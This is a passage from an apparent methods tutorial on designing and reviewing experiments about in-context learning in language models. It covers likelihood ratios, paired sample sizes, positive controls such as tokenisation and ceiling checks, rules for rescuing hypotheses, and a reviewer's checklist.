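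The data favour a rule-follower that is right 65 per cent of the time over guessing, with a likelihood ratio of about 240 to 1. But 65 per cent is the observed score, so some of this advantage comes from choosing the hypothesis after seeing the data, and the ratio isn't adjusted for that choice. Mayo (2025) likewise criticises Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios used as tests, for not reflecting error probabilities, such as how often the researchers' procedure would favour a false hypothesis. In *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), Mayo adds that a ratio stays the same if researchers keep collecting data until they like the result, although this makes an erroneous result more likely.

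Many Bayesian statisticians reply that once the data have been collected, only the data matter. The researchers don't have to settle this dispute, because if they specify each rival explanation's expected rate and the number of items beforehand, they can report both the likelihood ratio and the procedure's error rates.

### Separating the two survivors

To distinguish renaming from learning, the researchers can use the rule that gives each of 40 features of a review a random positive or negative point, since almost no permitted combination of training tasks will match it. They compare the model with the best combination on the same reviews, which lets them analyse the difference review by review. Miller recommends this kind of pairing and gives the sample size as

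$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\text{variance of the paired difference}}{(\text{smallest lead that matters})^2}$$

for a 5 per cent error rate and 80 per cent power. If exactly one of the two is right on 40 per cent of the reviews, and the smallest lead that matters is 8 points, the researchers need about 480 reviews. Learning predicts that the model will take the lead with enough demonstrations, and compositional task selection predicts that it never will. If an equivalence test shows that the lead is smaller than 8 points, the result counts against learning, provided that the two controls for this rule, the feature questions and the logistic regression, both succeed.

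### If the model had scored 50 per cent

Now suppose the model had scored 50 per cent on the 400 relabelled reviews, with an interval of 45 to 55. This result is fairly precise and is just what selection among training tasks predicts. It could still be misleading, and testing more reviews wouldn't help. The researchers need positive controls, which are conditions where the model should succeed if the experiment works.

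| Possible fault | Positive control | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| The model is too weak for the task | "Positive" and "Negative" as labels, in a template that works for other models | It can't judge sentiment, so its failure with new labels says nothing about learning |
| The template is bad | "Positive" and "Negative" in the study's own template | If the model passed the first control, the template is to blame |
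| Tokenisation distorts the scoring | A query identical to one of the "lamp" or "river" demonstrations | The script may be scoring the wrong tokens, since even copying would give the right word |
| Accuracy is close to its ceiling | Correct answers to some test reviews, placed in the prompt | If accuracy barely rises, the comparison couldn't have detected recall |

Tokenisation faults are easy to overlook. Many models have different tokens for "lamp" with and without a space before it, so a script that looks up the wrong one compares two probabilities that are both close to zero. Two label words can also begin with the same token, and a script that reads only the first token can't tell them apart. One of Yang and colleagues' controls was a token-aligned version of their Quechua task, and the models kept the same order in it.

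A ceiling causes a different kind of misleading null result, in which two scores are almost equal because both are near the maximum. If the model had scored 96 per cent on the newer reviews, memory could have added at most 4 points on the older ones. The equivalence test with a 10-point bound would then have passed no matter how many answers the model had memorised.

The plan should specify which controls must succeed before a null result counts. Yang and colleagues preregistered such a rule for the composition tests they used after further training. For SmolLM2-1.7B, five external evaluations didn't qualify, so the researchers reported the differences on those evaluations as descriptive only. They based their conclusion about transfer on larger models that had started well above the floor.

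Even a null result with good controls applies only to the way the study tested the hypothesis. Lakens notes that sceptics can always question whether the experimenters were competent, and that only an independent replication can address this doubt.

### A rule for rescues

Popper's rule for auxiliary assumptions also applies to changed hypotheses. A defender may change a hypothesis after a bad result if the new version makes a new prediction that could fail. The prediction normally has to concern new data because, as Lakens points out, researchers can't test a hypothesis on the data that suggested it.

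In the invented study, a defender of task selection might say that the search of the corpus missed reviews that people had labelled with "lamp" and "river", sometimes with the meanings of the two labels swapped. So far, this explains the 71 per cent result and predicts nothing else. But if these two words are special, other words shouldn't work as labels. To test this, the researchers draw 40 new pairs of words at random and write ten new reviews for each pair. The defender agrees beforehand that, if the explanation is right, the average accuracy should be at most 55 per cent.

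If the model scores 52 per cent, the rescue has passed a test it could have failed, and the original refutation no longer stands. If it scores 69 per cent, the rescue has failed. A defender who then says the corpus must have contained all 40 pairs is no longer making predictions. The defender can still move to compositional task selection, but only with a limit on the pieces and the length of the chain.

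The requirement for new data has exceptions. Mayo describes working out what kind of car had dented hers by looking for a tail fin that matched the dent exactly. The dent both suggested the hypothesis and tested it, because almost no other kind of fin could have left that shape. If the defender searched the corpus again and found thousands of reviews labelled "lamp" and "river", that would be similarly strong evidence that the rules were training tasks, even though the awkward result prompted the search.

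The researchers may also need to change their plan. If they discover that one template cut off the last demonstration, excluding that template improves the test. *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* says that a deviation can make a test either more severe or less severe. The researchers should report the change and give the result with and without that template.

### A reviewer's checklist

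1. Which tasks could the model have selected from, and what score did the authors say would contradict their claim?
2. Did they fix the scoring, the number of items and the criteria for an inconclusive result before running the model?
3. Could selection, copying and memorised answers, mixed in any proportion, have produced the main result?
4. How many templates did they use, and do the error bars allow for differences between them?
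5. Where they claim "no difference", what bound did they set, and how likely was the study to establish equivalence?
6. If they report a likelihood ratio, when did they choose the two hypotheses, and does the winner beat guessing?
7. If they report a null result, did the positive controls succeed with the same model and label words?
8. If they changed the hypothesis afterwards, what new result would refute it?
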